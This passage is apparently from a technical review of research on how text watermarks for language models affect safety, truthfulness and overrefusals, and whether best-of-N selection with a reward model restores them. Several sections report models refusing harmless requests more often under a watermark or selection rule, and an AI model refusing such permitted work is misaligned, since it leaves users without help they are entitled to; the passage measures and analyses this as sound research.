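| 1% | 3.7% | 3.7 |
| 0.1% | 0.6% | 5.9 |

These shifts compound over a text. If the model gives a 90% probability to each of ten tokens in a row, it produces the whole sequence 35% of the time. The modified watermark lowers this to 13%.

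Verma and colleagues describe the distortion as bounded, because in the two-token case no probability moves by more than about 8 percentage points. But the relative change is unbounded, because the watermark multiplies a small probability p by about ln(1/p) − 1, which grows without limit as p shrinks. A harmful answer that the model would give once in a thousand times becomes about six times as common, whereas the green-list watermark only doubles its frequency.

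With more than two possible tokens, the loss can also exceed 8 points. If a 90% token has ten alternatives at 1% each, its average probability falls to about 72%, and the probability of ten such tokens in a row falls below 4%. This affects much of an ordinary text. Tsur and colleagues found that, in routine tasks, over 90% of the distributions from Llama and Mistral models gave the top token a probability of at least one half. The modified watermark noticeably reduces that probability unless the token is nearly certain.

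The key still matters. With the values 0.97 and 0.40, the modified watermark raises the probability of "comply" from 5% to 61%, compared with 100% under the standard scheme and 28% under the least favourable colouring of the green list.

Both watermarks pushed Phi-3-Mini towards refusals and Qwen2-7B away from them, possibly because they raise the probability of whichever kind of answer has more possible openings. Suppose a model refuses half the time, always with the same first token, and otherwise starts a helpful answer with one of ten equally likely tokens. Averaged over keys, the modified Gumbel watermark raises the share of helpful answers from 50% to about 65%, and the green list raises it to about 59%, because both move probability from the single likely token to the less likely ones.

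Refusals tend to begin with a few stock phrases, so this effect should usually favour compliance. Most of the models that Verma and colleagues tested did become less safe. Phi-3-Mini fits this explanation only if its refusals begin in more ways than its helpful answers do, which would be easy to check from its first-token probabilities.

### Which version caused the harm?

Verma and colleagues do not make clear which Gumbel watermark they used to measure the harm. Their background section defines the standard scheme. They call the watermark distortion-free when discussing the results, and contrast it with the "distortion-based" green list when comparing model sizes.

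Other passages suggest that they used the modified scheme. According to the introduction to the 2025 version, they evaluated it on the four main models, and an appendix to the journal version describes their software as supporting the green list and "our modified Gumbel scheme". Their charts also show reward rising steadily from one candidate to several. Producing several different candidates requires the modified scheme, so the single candidate at the start of the curve probably came from it too.

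The modified version therefore seems more likely, at least for the reward measurements. If the experiments used it throughout, the results are not evidence that a distortion-free watermark does harm. Flattening alone could have caused some of the measured harm, and an unlucky key could have added more. If the experiments used the standard scheme, an average over keys should show no change, so the key or repeated contexts would have to explain the results.

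### Testing many keys

An experiment could separate these explanations by running the same prompts through the standard Gumbel watermark, the modified one and the green list, with perhaps 50 random keys each. It would also need 50 runs without a watermark, to show how much the results vary by chance. For each watermark, the average change from the unwatermarked runs would measure the harm done by the scheme itself. Any variation between keys beyond the variation between unwatermarked runs would measure the effect of the key.

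For the standard scheme, the average change across keys should be close to zero if the software masks repeated contexts, even if individual keys differ widely. The modified scheme and the green list should show an average change as well as differences between keys. If the chat format causes these differences, they should shrink sharply when the runs are repeated with the first few tokens unwatermarked.

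Testing fifty keys on the 4,499 safety and overrefusal prompts would require about 225,000 answers per model and watermark, which is manageable for small models. A preliminary test would take less computation because it doesn't need full answers. The researchers could record the model's first-token probabilities once for each prompt and then calculate which token each of 10,000 keys would pick. If the share of refusals hardly changed from key to key, the key's chance effect on the first token could not explain a shift as large as Phi-3-Mini's.

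## Can resampling restore the original distribution?

A provider with a fixed key can resample watermarked output to restore the model's original distribution, but the result no longer carries a watermark. No method can avoid this, because a detector works only if the watermarked and original distributions differ. Resampling can instead restore chosen properties of the answers, such as the share that are unsafe, while keeping the watermark.

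### Undoing the green list token by token

The exact method is rejection sampling, which John von Neumann described in 1951. The software draws from one distribution and accepts each draw with a computed probability, so that the accepted draws follow another distribution. The acceptance probability has to be proportional to the ratio between the draw's probability under the target and its probability under the source. For the green-list watermark, that ratio is

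p(t)/q(t) = Z · exp(−δ · 1[t is green])

The ratio is largest for red tokens, where it equals Z. Dividing the ratio by Z gives an acceptance probability of 1 for red tokens and exp(−δ) for green tokens. With δ = 2, the software keeps every red token and 13.5% of the green ones, and draws again after each rejection.

The probability of drawing token t and accepting it is q(t) · p(t)/(Z · q(t)), or p(t)/Z. This is proportional to p(t), so the accepted tokens follow the original distribution exactly. Summed over the vocabulary it comes to 1/Z, so each accepted token takes Z draws on average. If w is the share of the model's probability on green tokens, then

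Z = 1 + w(exp(δ) − 1)

which is about 2.6 for δ = 2 and w = 0.25.

In the invented case where only "comply" is green, the watermarked model complies 28% of the time. The sampler keeps all the refusals (72% of all draws) and 13.5% of the "comply" draws (3.8% of all draws). "Comply" then makes up 5% of the tokens it keeps, as in the original model.

The extra draws take almost no compute, because the model computes its logits only once per position. But the accepted tokens are green no more often than in unwatermarked text, so the watermark can't be detected. Rejecting tokens this way therefore has the same effect as switching the watermark off. The software that adds the bonus could do that more simply by sampling from the original logits, which it already has.

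The same method works for the modified Gumbel watermark, with an acceptance probability proportional to −ln r(t). With the earlier values of 0.97 for "comply" and 0.40 for "refuse", the sampler keeps every "refuse" draw and 3.3% of the "comply" draws. This lowers compliance from 61% to the original 5% and takes 2.5 draws on average. The method does not work for the standard Gumbel watermark, because that watermark produces only one text per key and prompt.

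### Why whole texts are so much harder

Best-of-N chooses among finished texts, so a provider has to draw whole texts rather than single tokens. Suppose that Z is 2.6 at each of 100 steps. The ratio between a text's original and watermarked probability then reaches its maximum, 2.6¹⁰⁰, when the text has no green tokens. Exact rejection therefore needs about 3 × 10⁴¹ texts on average, compared with 260 token draws for the token-by-token method. The difference is so large because each rejection discards all 100 tokens instead of one.

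A provider could approximate the original distribution by drawing N candidates, weighting each by the ratio of its original probability to its watermarked probability, and returning one with a probability proportional to its weight. Importance sampling uses the same weights to estimate an average under one distribution (the target) from draws made under another (the source). Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that the number of draws needed is roughly exp(KL), where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the target from the source. Somewhat more draws are enough and far fewer are not, provided that the logarithm of the weight doesn't vary much around its mean.

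For the green list, the divergence per token is ln Z − δw = 0.954 − 0.5 = 0.454 nats. Over 100 tokens this adds up to 45.4 nats, so resampling would need about exp(45.4) ≈ 5 × 10¹⁹ samples. The logarithm of the weight has a standard deviation of 8.7 nats, so this estimate could be off by about four powers of ten in either direction, but even the low end is too many samples to be practical.

| Length of text | Token draws, rejecting tokens | Texts drawn, reweighting | Texts drawn, exact rejection |
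|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 26 | 90 | 14,000 |
| 50 tokens | 130 | 7 × 10⁹ | 5 × 10²⁰ |
| 100 tokens | 260 | 5 × 10¹⁹ | 3 × 10⁴¹ |

The more traditional calculation, based on the variance of the weights, would give about 10³¹ texts for 100 tokens. That figure is too high because rare, very large weights dominate the variance, as *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) explains. Past the threshold, the guaranteed error falls only with the fourth root of the number of draws, so halving it takes sixteen times as many draws.

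With a realistic number of candidates, reweighting hardly helps. Under these assumptions, a watermarked text has about 71 green tokens out of 100, compared with 25 in an unwatermarked one. Among 100 candidates, the one with the fewest green tokens typically has about 60, and the weights strongly favour it. The detector would give that text a score of about z = 8, twice the usual threshold of 4.

A different selection rule would not solve the problem. Block and Polyanskiy (2023) show in *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling* that no rule for selecting one of N draws can make an outcome more than N times as likely as it is in a single draw. In the example, an unwatermarked text has 45 or fewer green tokens more than 99.99% of the time. The probability is less than one in ten million for a watermarked text, so it is less than one in 100,000 for a text selected from 100 watermarked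 candidates. The selected texts can therefore almost always be distinguished from unwatermarked ones, even if the provider uses the key to select them.

Block and Polyanskiy also show that von Neumann's sampler is close to the best possible if it is modified slightly to ignore outcomes whose ratio exceeds some cap M. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) applies this to language models. Its error bound has two parts: the probability that the target distribution gives to outcomes above the cap, and the chance that the sampler accepts none of its N candidates. A lower cap makes acceptance more likely but excludes more of the target. For the 100-token text, any cap low enough to work with a practical number of candidates excludes nearly all of the target distribution.

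These numbers depend on how predictable each token is. Suppose that each of the 100 choices is instead between two tokens with probabilities of 95% and 5%. The divergence, averaged over colourings, then falls to 0.044 nats per token, and reweighting would need only on the order of 100 candidates. But the watermarked text would have only about 30 green tokens, which gives a z-score of roughly 1.2. The detector would therefore usually miss texts that can be restored with so few candidates, even without resampling.

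### Detection requires a difference

The link between restoring and detecting holds for every watermark. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between their probabilities for the same set of outcomes. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no outcomes in common.

Take one prompt and one key, and let A be the set of texts that the detector flags. The watermarked model produces a text in A with a probability equal to the detection rate. The original model does so with a probability equal to the false positive rate on its own text. The total variation distance is at least the difference for this particular set, so

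distance ≥ detection rate − false positive rate

The same inequality holds for rates averaged over many prompts and keys, with the average distance on the left.

Verma and colleagues report a false negative rate of 6.5% and a false positive rate of 5.9% for LLaMA-3.1-8B with the green-list watermark. They do not say which texts they used to measure false positives. If they used the model's own unwatermarked answers, the average distance between those and the watermarked answers is at least 0.935 − 0.059 = 0.876. If they used human writing, this bound applies instead to the distance between watermarked answers and human writing.

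A better detector gives a higher lower bound on the average distance. *VOW* (Luan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a green-list watermark that an outside organisation can check for without showing its text to the provider. The detector caught 99.4% of watermarked 200-token texts at a nominal false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, and flagged six of a million unwatermarked texts. The nominal rate assumes only that the text was chosen independently of the key, which is true of the model's own unwatermarked answers, so the average distance is at least 0.99.

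The inequality also limits any repair, because the detection rate can't exceed the false positive rate plus the distance between the repaired and original distributions. If a method brought the answers within 0.1 of the original distribution, a detector with a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 would catch at most about 10% of them. If a method restored the distribution exactly, the detector would flag watermarked answers just as often as unwatermarked ones, so it couldn't tell them apart.

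The inequality also applies to undetectable watermarks, because it concerns the distribution under the key that the detector uses. Verma and colleagues mention schemes whose output no efficient test can tell from the original model's, even after many queries, but that guarantee holds only for tests run without the key.

### Restoring a property

A large distance doesn't mean the watermarked model is less safe. Two distributions can be as far apart as possible and still contain the same share of unsafe answers, if they differ only in the choice between equally good words.

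Any property of a model's answers, such as the mean reward or the rate of unsafe answers, is an average of some number assigned to each text. Two distributions are identical only if all such averages agree. One of these averages is the share of texts that the detector flags, so a repair that restores the original distribution must also return that share to its original level. A repair that restores only the rate of unsafe answers can leave the share of flagged texts unchanged.

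Rejection sampling can restore the original distribution if it works on kinds of answer instead of individual texts. Suppose again that the original model complies with a harmful request 5% of the time and the watermarked model 28%. The provider draws a watermarked answer and classifies it. It keeps every refusal and 13.5% of the compliant answers, and otherwise draws again. The returned answers then comply 5% of the time, and the provider generates an average of 1.3 answers per request. The sampler doesn't use the colours of the tokens, so each refusal it returns is an ordinary watermarked refusal.

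Rebalancing kinds of answer takes far less computation than rebalancing individual texts because there are only two kinds. The largest ratio of original to watermarked probability for a kind of answer is 0.95/0.72, or about 1.3, however long the answers are. For individual texts, the largest ratio in the 100-token example was 3 × 10⁴¹.

In this example, the provider has to know the original rate for the request. Estimating a rate of 5% with a standard error of one percentage point takes nearly 500 unwatermarked answers to the same prompt. A provider can more easily estimate an average over many prompts and choose one acceptance rate to match it, but the rates for individual prompts may still be wrong. For example, a model that complies 10% of the time with half of all harmful requests and never with the rest has the same average as one that complies 5% of the time with every harmful request.

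Most providers would prefer a compliance rate below the original 5%. With a perfect classifier, a provider could draw two candidates and return a refusal if there is one, which would lower compliance from 28% to 7.8%. Three candidates would lower it to 2.2%, below the original rate. Alignment Resampling follows the same logic but uses a reward model to choose the response. Verma and colleagues write that it restores alignment. By this they mean that measures such as truthfulness scores and counts of unsafe answers return to their earlier levels or improve on them.

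The limit of an N-fold increase helps the provider here, because it also caps the detector's miss rate. If the detector misses 6.5% of single answers, it misses at most 13% of answers chosen from two candidates, however the provider chooses. Verma and colleagues found that best-of-2 selection left the watermark almost intact, with a miss rate of 6.4% for the green-list watermark. For the Gumbel watermark, the rate rose from 2.5% to 3.3%, within the limit of 5%. By the inequality above, and with the same proviso about false positives, the selected green-list answers were still at least 0.877 from the original distribution.

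A provider can also restore the original distribution of the first five tokens of every answer exactly, under every key, by rejecting tokens at those positions. This takes about 13 token draws and has the same effect on the distribution of those tokens as leaving them unwatermarked. It does not repair damage that begins later in the answer.

### Restoring the average over keys

The inequality concerns the distribution under each key, so the average over keys can still match the original model, as it does with the standard Gumbel watermark. Gloaguen and colleagues call a limit on the distortion under each key a hard constraint, and a limit on the average distortion a soft one. They prove that, with continuous random scores, the best watermark under a soft constraint alone always gives the same text for the same prompt. In their tests with LLaMA-3.1-8B, they set each watermark's strength so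 that the detector caught 95% of texts. Watermarks with soft constraints had the best text quality but the least variety among 100 answers to the same question.

Resampling can bring the green list closer to this kind of average. In the invented case, compliance averages 8.5% over colourings. If the software accepts every "refuse" draw but only 53% of "comply" draws, whatever their colours, the average returns to 5%. The watermark survives because the compliance rate still depends on the colours. It is 17% if only "comply" is green, 0.4% if only "refuse" is, and 2.7% otherwise.

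A provider with a single key benefits little from the restored average, because its users get only one of the three rates. That rate typically differs from 5% by about 6 percentage points. If the provider picked at random from 36 keys for each conversation, its overall rate would typically differ from 5% by about 1 point.

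## What happens when a reward model picks the best watermarked answer?

Alignment Resampling uses best-of-N: it generates several watermarked answers and keeps the one a reward model scores highest. It does not try to restore the model's original distribution. Verma and colleagues found that two to four candidates were usually enough to return safety, overrefusals and truthfulness to their unwatermarked levels or better, and that the detector still found the watermark about as often as before. Their evidence is weaker for truthfulness than for safety, because the reward model had probably trained on the truthfulness questions.

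### The procedure

For a prompt x, the method has three steps:

1. The watermarked model generates N answers, y₁ to y_N, independently of one another.
2. The reward model R computes a score R(x, yᵢ) for each answer.
3. The software returns the answer with the highest score and discards the rest.

The software needs neither the key nor the original model's probabilities for this. With the Gumbel watermark, it has to use the modified version described earlier, since the standard version would produce N identical answers.

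Most of the work falls to the reward model. The main experiments used ArmoRM, which Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. ArmoRM first computes 19 separate ratings of an answer, including helpfulness, truthfulness, code style and whether the answer is safe. A second, smaller network called the gating layer then computes a weight for each rating, using only the prompt. The weights are never negative and add up to one. The final score is

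R(x, y) = Σ gₖ(x) · (rₖ(x, y) − λₖ · v(x, y))

where rₖ is the k-th rating, gₖ is its weight and v is a rating of how wordy the answer is. Most of the ratings rose with wordiness, so Wang and colleagues chose each λₖ to remove that correlation on a reference dataset.

The weights depend on the prompt because safety should count for a lot when a request is dangerous and for little when it is a maths problem. This suits a watermarked model, which may refuse too little or too much. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a harmful request gives safety a weight of 0.8 and helpfulness 0.2. A refusal rated 1 for safety and 0.2 for helpfulness scores 0.84, and a compliant answer rated 0.1 and 0.9 scores 0.26, so the scorer picks the refusal. For the harmless question about killing a Python process, the weights might be 0.1 and 0.9. A refusal rated 1 and 0.1 then scores 0.19, and a useful answer rated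 0.9 on both scores 0.90, so the scorer picks the answer.

ArmoRM doesn't always give the better answer the higher score. RewardBench tests reward models on pairs of answers in which one is known to be better. ArmoRM did so in 92.2% of the safety pairs and 76.8% of a set of difficult chat pairs.

### Safety, overrefusals and truthfulness

With ArmoRM as the scorer, best-of-N reduced unsafe answers for both watermarks in all four small models that Verma and colleagues tested. The reductions were especially large for malware, illegal activity and economic harm, the categories in which the watermarks had caused much of the harm.

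Overrefusals fell too, so the models had not become safer merely by refusing more, as Phi-3-Mini had under the watermark alone. An unlucky key tends to reduce one kind of error while increasing the other, but a reward model that takes the prompt into account can reduce both.

Truthfulness scores also rose in every model. Some models passed their unwatermarked score with only two candidates, and all of them matched or exceeded it with four. The 2025 version of the paper concludes that two candidates are enough to restore all three properties in these models. The abstract of the 2026 version makes the weaker claim that two to four candidates "largely" restore alignment.

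All these comparisons are between the best of several watermarked answers and a single unwatermarked one. Best-of-N also improves answers from models without a watermark, so the watermark may still be doing harm even when the best watermarked answer matches the unwatermarked one.

When Verma and colleagues used four candidates on the three larger models, most categories of unsafe answer returned to their unwatermarked levels, and some fell below them. The improvement was greatest where the watermark had done the most damage, as simple arithmetic predicts. If a model complies with a harmful request with probability p and the scorer always ranks a refusal first, best-of-4 lowers compliance to p⁴. Compliance would then fall by about 29 percentage points from a rate of 30%, but by only about 5 from a rate of 5%.

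Verma and colleagues also report near-complete recovery of truthfulness in the larger models. But watermarking had barely reduced truthfulness in Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-27B, so only Mistral-Small-24B is a real test of the repair.

### A second reward model

Verma and colleagues repeated the experiments on the four small models with a reward model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series to check whether the repair depended on the quirks of a single scorer. According to *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), the series was trained on 26 million curated preference pairs, and its 8-billion-parameter version ranked first among open reward models on seven benchmarks.

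The results were similar. Unsafe answers became less common in the same high-risk categories, and choosing from four candidates brought truthfulness to at least its unwatermarked level in every model. The one exception was Phi-3-Mini with the green-list watermark, which still refused slightly more harmless requests than it had without a watermark.

The exception may have occurred because Phi-3-Mini refused some harmless requests in every candidate, leaving no acceptable answer to pick, or because the Skywork model scored some refusals above acceptable answers. The second reason seems more likely, because ArmoRM reduced Phi-3-Mini's overrefusals under the same watermark, so the candidates must have included enough acceptable answers. If Skywork did score some refusals too high, a provider's choice of reward model also affects how cautious the repaired model is.

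Verma and colleagues describe the two scorers as independently trained, with different architectures and training objectives, but both start from 8-billion-parameter Llama models of the same generation. They could therefore share blind spots that come from the underlying language model.

They also consider whether reward models trained on ordinary text can judge watermarked text. They assert, without testing it, that both kinds of text have the same basic language structures. The results are better evidence that reward models can do this, because a scorer that couldn't rank watermarked answers would have chosen more or less at random, and safety and truthfulness would not have improved.

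### Had the reward model seen the test questions?

The recovery would mean less if ArmoRM had trained on the test material. Verma and colleagues checked and found that ArmoRM's training and their own tests both drew on BeaverTails, which supplied 699 of the 3,819 harmful test prompts, and Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data. They say they used only the held-out test portions of both.

That reply does not cover the truthfulness test. ArmoRM also trained on UltraFeedback, a collection of answers that GPT-4 rated for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction-following. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) write in *UltraFeedback* that they included all the instructions from TruthfulQA, the benchmark Verma and colleagues used to measure truthfulness. They had GPT-4 rate four models' answers to each question.

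Wang and colleagues very probably trained ArmoRM on these rated answers. They list about 240,000 UltraFeedback examples for the ratings, out of 255,864 in the full dataset. They also list 340,000 pairs for the gating layer, which matches the size of the complete set. Cui and colleagues advise researchers to remove their own test questions from UltraFeedback before training on it, but Wang and colleagues don't mention doing so.

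It is hard to say how much this inflated the truthfulness scores. The layer that produces ArmoRM's ratings has only about 78,000 weights, too few to memorise thousands of answers. The larger risk is in the underlying language model, which Wang and colleagues took from an earlier reward model and did not retrain. That earlier model probably learned from many of the same preference pairs, and it has billions of parameters to store them in. The Skywork result would be a useful cross-check, but the published leakage analysis covers only ArmoRM.

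The overlap does not affect the finding that watermarks lower truthfulness, since those tests did not use a reward model. But it means the recovery could be smaller on questions the reward model was not trained on, which are mostly what a provider's users will ask.

The safety evidence is less exposed to overlap with ArmoRM's training data. Two of the prompt collections, SAP200 and AdvBench (2,120 prompts in total), are not on Verma and colleagues' list of that data. However, the list omits PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, which Wang and colleagues also used to train the gating layer. This safety dataset comes from the same research project as BeaverTails, and using the held-out part of BeaverTails would not exclude prompts that also appear in PKU-SafeRLHF-30K.

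The scorer and the judge may also share biases. GPT-4 supplied five of the 19 ratings that ArmoRM learned to predict, and GPT-4o-mini, from the same developer, judged whether the selected answers were safe and truthful. If ArmoRM and GPT-4o-mini both overrate confident, well-organised answers, selection would raise the judge's scores more than it improved the answers. The judge had reference answers for the truthfulness questions, which should limit the problem there, but only written instructions for safety. People could check a few hundred of the selected answers at little cost, which would be more informative than using a third reward model.

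No other research group appears to have repeated the recovery experiments. Verma and colleagues released their software, so repeating the experiments on newer models would not be difficult.

### Choosing the most predictable answer instead

Any improvement from resampling comes from how the software chooses among the candidates. If a provider drew four candidates and returned one at random, the result would have the same distribution as a single draw.

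Verma and colleagues tested whether a simpler choice would do. Instead of using a reward model, they returned the candidate with the lowest perplexity. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) · Σ ln p(yₜ))

The sum runs over the T tokens of the text, and p(yₜ) is the probability that the model gives to token yₜ, given the tokens before it. Fluent, conventional text has low perplexity, and watermarking tends to raise it.

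Letting a reward model pick the best watermarked answer did not raise the average reward for LLaMA-3.1-8B with the green-list watermark. With the Gumbel watermark, the reward rose slightly, but more candidates did not raise it further. Qwen2.5-14B's reward also rose slightly and then levelled off.

Comparing rewards is not quite fair to the perplexity rule, though. ArmoRM measured the reward, so choosing by ArmoRM's score had to raise it, because the highest of four scores is never below their average. The safety and truthfulness tests are a better comparison because a different model judged the answers. Choosing by perplexity failed on these tests too. Truthfulness did not improve, and LLaMA-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B still gave more unsafe answers than they did without a watermark, as did Qwen2-7B under the Gumbel watermark. Phi-3-Mini gave fewer unsafe answers, but only by refusing more harmless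 requests as well.

Under the green-list watermark, Qwen2-7B's single answers were slightly less safe than its unwatermarked ones, with fewer overrefusals, but its lowest-perplexity answers were safer, with more overrefusals. Refusals consist largely of stock phrases, so the most predictable candidate may often have been a refusal. This explanation would also fit Phi-3-Mini's results, but it doesn't explain why LLaMA and Mistral stayed less safe.

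Verma and colleagues conclude that watermarking itself reduces alignment, and that higher perplexity doesn't fully explain the loss. Their experiment supports only the weaker claim that picking fluent candidates doesn't repair the loss. Even the most predictable of a few watermarked answers may be less predictable than a typical unwatermarked one, so the experiment may not have removed the difference in perplexity. A direct test would compare watermarked and unwatermarked answers with the same perplexity to see whether the watermarked ones are still less safe.

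### Can the detector still find the watermark?

A reward model could accidentally undo the watermark if the answers it scored highest also tended to have the weakest watermark. Verma and colleagues checked this with 1,024 prompts and N = 2. They measured detection with the F1 score, which combines the share of watermarked texts that the detector flags with the share of flagged texts that are actually watermarked. For LLaMA-3.1-8B, F1 stayed at 0.937 with the green list and fell from 0.959 to 0.955 with Gumbel.

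The Gumbel decline corresponds to about 8 more missed texts out of 1,024, a difference that chance alone could easily produce.

The more serious problem is the detector's threshold. The false positive rate was between 4 and 10% across the models tested, and 5.9% for LLaMA. Suppose a teacher checks 1,000 essays, of which 100 are watermarked. With LLaMA's error rates, the detector flags about 94 of the watermarked essays and 53 of the other 900, so more than a third of the flagged essays would be false positives. The reported F1 scores don't reflect this because they correspond to a test set in which half the texts are watermarked.

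Other work uses much stricter thresholds. *MarkTune* (2025) compares watermarks at a false positive rate of 1%, and several of the studies described earlier use 1 in 100,000. One reason for the high error rates may be the low entropy of chat models. Bahri and Wieting (2026), in *Improving Detection of Watermarked Language Models*, point out that instruction tuning and reinforcement learning can reduce a model's entropy so far that the watermark alone is hard to detect. They got better results by combining a watermark detector with one that does not rely on the watermark.

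In the experiment, selection had little effect on a fairly lenient detector. It remains untested whether selection matters more at a stricter threshold that a school or court could use.

### The N-fold limit

The N-fold limit, which earlier capped the miss rate for two candidates, follows from a short argument and holds at any threshold. Call any undesirable property of an answer a fault, and let m be the probability that a single watermarked draw has it. The returned answer is one of the N candidates, so it can have the fault only if at least one candidate does. The probability that at least one candidate has it is no more than the sum of the N individual probabilities. This last step is known as the union bound, and it gives

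P(the returned answer has the fault) ≤ N · m

The scorer doesn't appear anywhere in the argument. The limit holds even for a reward model that always picks the worst candidate. If the candidates are independent, as they are here for a given prompt and key, the limit is slightly tighter:

P(the returned answer has the fault) ≤ 1 − (1 − m)ᴺ

A watermark that the detector misses counts as a fault. Verma and colleagues measured detection only for N = 2, although some models needed four candidates to recover their truthfulness. The union bound covers the gap for LLaMA-3.1-8B:

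| Watermark | Missed, single answer | Missed, best of 2 | Limit for N = 2 | Limit for N = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green-list | 6.5% | 6.4% | 13% | 26% |
| Gumbel | 2.5% | 3.3% | 5% | 10% |

For independent candidates, the upper limits on the miss rate for N = 4 are 23.6% and 9.6%. The true rates are probably much lower, because reaching these limits would require the scorer to pick an undetectable candidate whenever one existed. If the score is unrelated to detectability, the miss rate stays at m for any N, and the measurements for N = 2 are close to m.

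On harmful prompts, an answer's reward score is probably related to how easily its watermark can be detected. A one-sentence refusal contains few tokens and few real choices of wording, so a detector often misses the watermark. A reward model that favours refusals would therefore raise the miss rate on those prompts. This matters little in practice, because few people need to trace the origin of a refusal.

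The limit may not help much at strict detection thresholds. Kirchenbauer and colleagues missed only 1.6% of their watermarked news texts, and best-of-4 could raise that miss rate to 6.2% at most. But Fernandez and colleagues, with a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 and δ = 2, missed 59% of watermarked chat answers. Four independent draws from that model would include at least one undetectable answer 97% of the time, so the limit is too high to be useful. A provider that wants strict detection on chat answers has to measure directly how selection changes the miss rate.

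The same limit applies to harmful content. If one watermarked answer in a million contains a particular dangerous error, best-of-4 returns it at most four times in a million. Rare faults therefore stay rare even if the reward model has never learned to recognise them or has learned to reward them.

However, this comparison is with a single watermarked answer, and the watermark may already have made the fault more common. If the original model chooses between two options and picks one of them once in a thousand times, the modified Gumbel watermark makes that option about six times as frequent. If the scorer mistakenly favoured that option, best-of-4 could return it up to 2.4% of the time, 24 times as often as the original model.

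### Does selection make answers more alike?

A scorer with fixed preferences might also make a model repetitive. Verma and colleagues measured this with the type-token ratio, the number of different words in a body of text divided by the total number of words. They computed it over all the answers to a set of prompts:

| Model and watermark | Single answer | Best of 2 | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
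| LLaMA-3.1-8B, Gumbel | 0.1000 | 0.1034 | +3.4% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, green-list | 0.1025 | 0.1056 | +3.0% |
| Phi-3-Mini, Gumbel | 0.1201 | 0.1132 | −5.7% |
| Phi-3-Mini, green-list | 0.1230 | 0.1184 | −3.7% |

They see no systematic loss of diversity, since the ratio rose for one model and fell for the other. They suggest that choosing among candidates can bring back words that the watermark would have suppressed in a single answer.

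The type-token ratio is a weak measure here because it depends on length. Longer texts repeat more of their words, so their ratio is lower even if the writing is just as varied. As a rule of thumb, the number of different words grows with roughly the square root of the text's length, so making answers 10% longer lowers the ratio by about 5%. Phi-3-Mini's ratio could therefore have fallen because its answers got longer. This would happen if full answers replaced short refusals, which would be an improvement.

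The ratio also doesn't measure how much the answers to repeated requests vary. Verma and colleagues accept that best-of-N reduces variety among answers to the same prompt, but they argue that users experience variety across prompts. That is true of someone who asks a series of different questions, but not of a user who presses "regenerate" to get a different story, or of a class of students who all ask for an essay on the same novel. Suppose a model ends a story happily half the time and sadly half the time, and the reward model always scores happy endings higher. With two candidates, 75% of the stories end happily, and with four, 94% do, even though the vocabulary across thousands of different prompts might hardly change.

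Researchers could measure this loss by generating 100 answers to each of a few dozen prompts, with and without selection, and comparing their meanings. The limit described above does not protect variety in the same way, because although it stops any one answer from becoming more than N times as common, less favoured answers can still almost disappear.

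## How many candidates are enough?

The number of candidates needed depends on the size of the watermark gap ε (the mean reward lost to the watermark) relative to the spread of rewards among answers to the same prompt. If rewards are normally distributed, two candidates close a gap of up to 0.56 standard deviations, and four close a gap of up to 1.03.

### The guarantee

Verma and colleagues prove a lower limit on what best-of-N restores. They assume that the rewards of watermarked answers are independent and Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and that unwatermarked answers have the same σ but a mean that is higher by ε. Then

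mean reward of the best of N watermarked answers − mean reward of one unwatermarked answer ≥ 0.678 · σ · √(ln N) − ε

where 0.678 is 1/√(π ln 2).

The proof breaks the difference into a loss and a gain. Replacing an unwatermarked answer with a single watermarked one loses ε. Replacing that single answer with the best of N gains M_N · σ, where M_N is the average of the largest of N draws from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The exact difference is therefore M_N · σ − ε, and the guarantee follows because M_N is at least 0.678 · √(ln N).

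The larger of two numbers is their average plus half the distance between them, so the average gain from choosing the better of two candidates is half the average distance between their rewards. The difference between two independent rewards is Gaussian with standard deviation √2 · σ, so its average size is √2 · σ · √(2/π), or 2σ/√π. The gain is half of that, σ/√π or 0.564σ, which matches the formula in the guarantee for N = 2.

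The appendix of the published version contains a sign error. Verma and colleagues define ε there as the watermarked mean minus the unwatermarked one, which is negative when the watermark does harm, so subtracting it would turn the harm into a benefit. The theorem is correct with the opposite sign, as defined above.

The bound is exact at N = 2 and gets looser as N grows, although they write that it is tight as N goes to infinity. For very large N, M_N approaches √2 · √(ln N), about twice the guaranteed amount. Their claim that the remaining loss then converges to ε is also wrong. If rewards were Gaussian, the gain would grow without limit, and the watermarked answers would eventually overtake a single unwatermarked one however large the gap.

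The constant √2 comes from an upper bound that Nobel (2023), in *Gaussian Extreme Values*, derives for the expected maximum of any N Gaussian rewards, independent or not. For any positive t, exp(t · largest reward) is at most the sum of exp(t · reward) over all N rewards. With rewards measured from their mean, that sum has mean N · exp(t²σ²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by t bounds the expected maximum by (ln N)/t + tσ²/2, which is smallest when t = √(2 ln N)/σ, where it equals σ · √(2 ln N).

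This limit is a poor estimate for practical values of N. In *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions*, DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov (2014) calculate an expected maximum of 2.25 for 50 draws, while the limit gives 2.80. Even for a billion draws, the limit gives 6.44, while the expected maximum is 6.09. They recommend not using the approximation unless N is "fantastically large".

Providers don't need either approximation, because exact values are available. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* lists them for up to 200 draws. In the table, each exact value is also the largest gap that N candidates can close:

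| Candidates N | Largest gap closed, in units of σ | Gap that the guarantee covers | Candidates the guarantee would require for the exact gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 5 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.80 | 11 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 0.98 | 83 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.13 | 891 |

The last column comes from solving the guarantee for N, which gives N = 2^(π(ε/σ)²). A provider that used this formula would generate far more candidates than it needs for any gap much above half a standard deviation.

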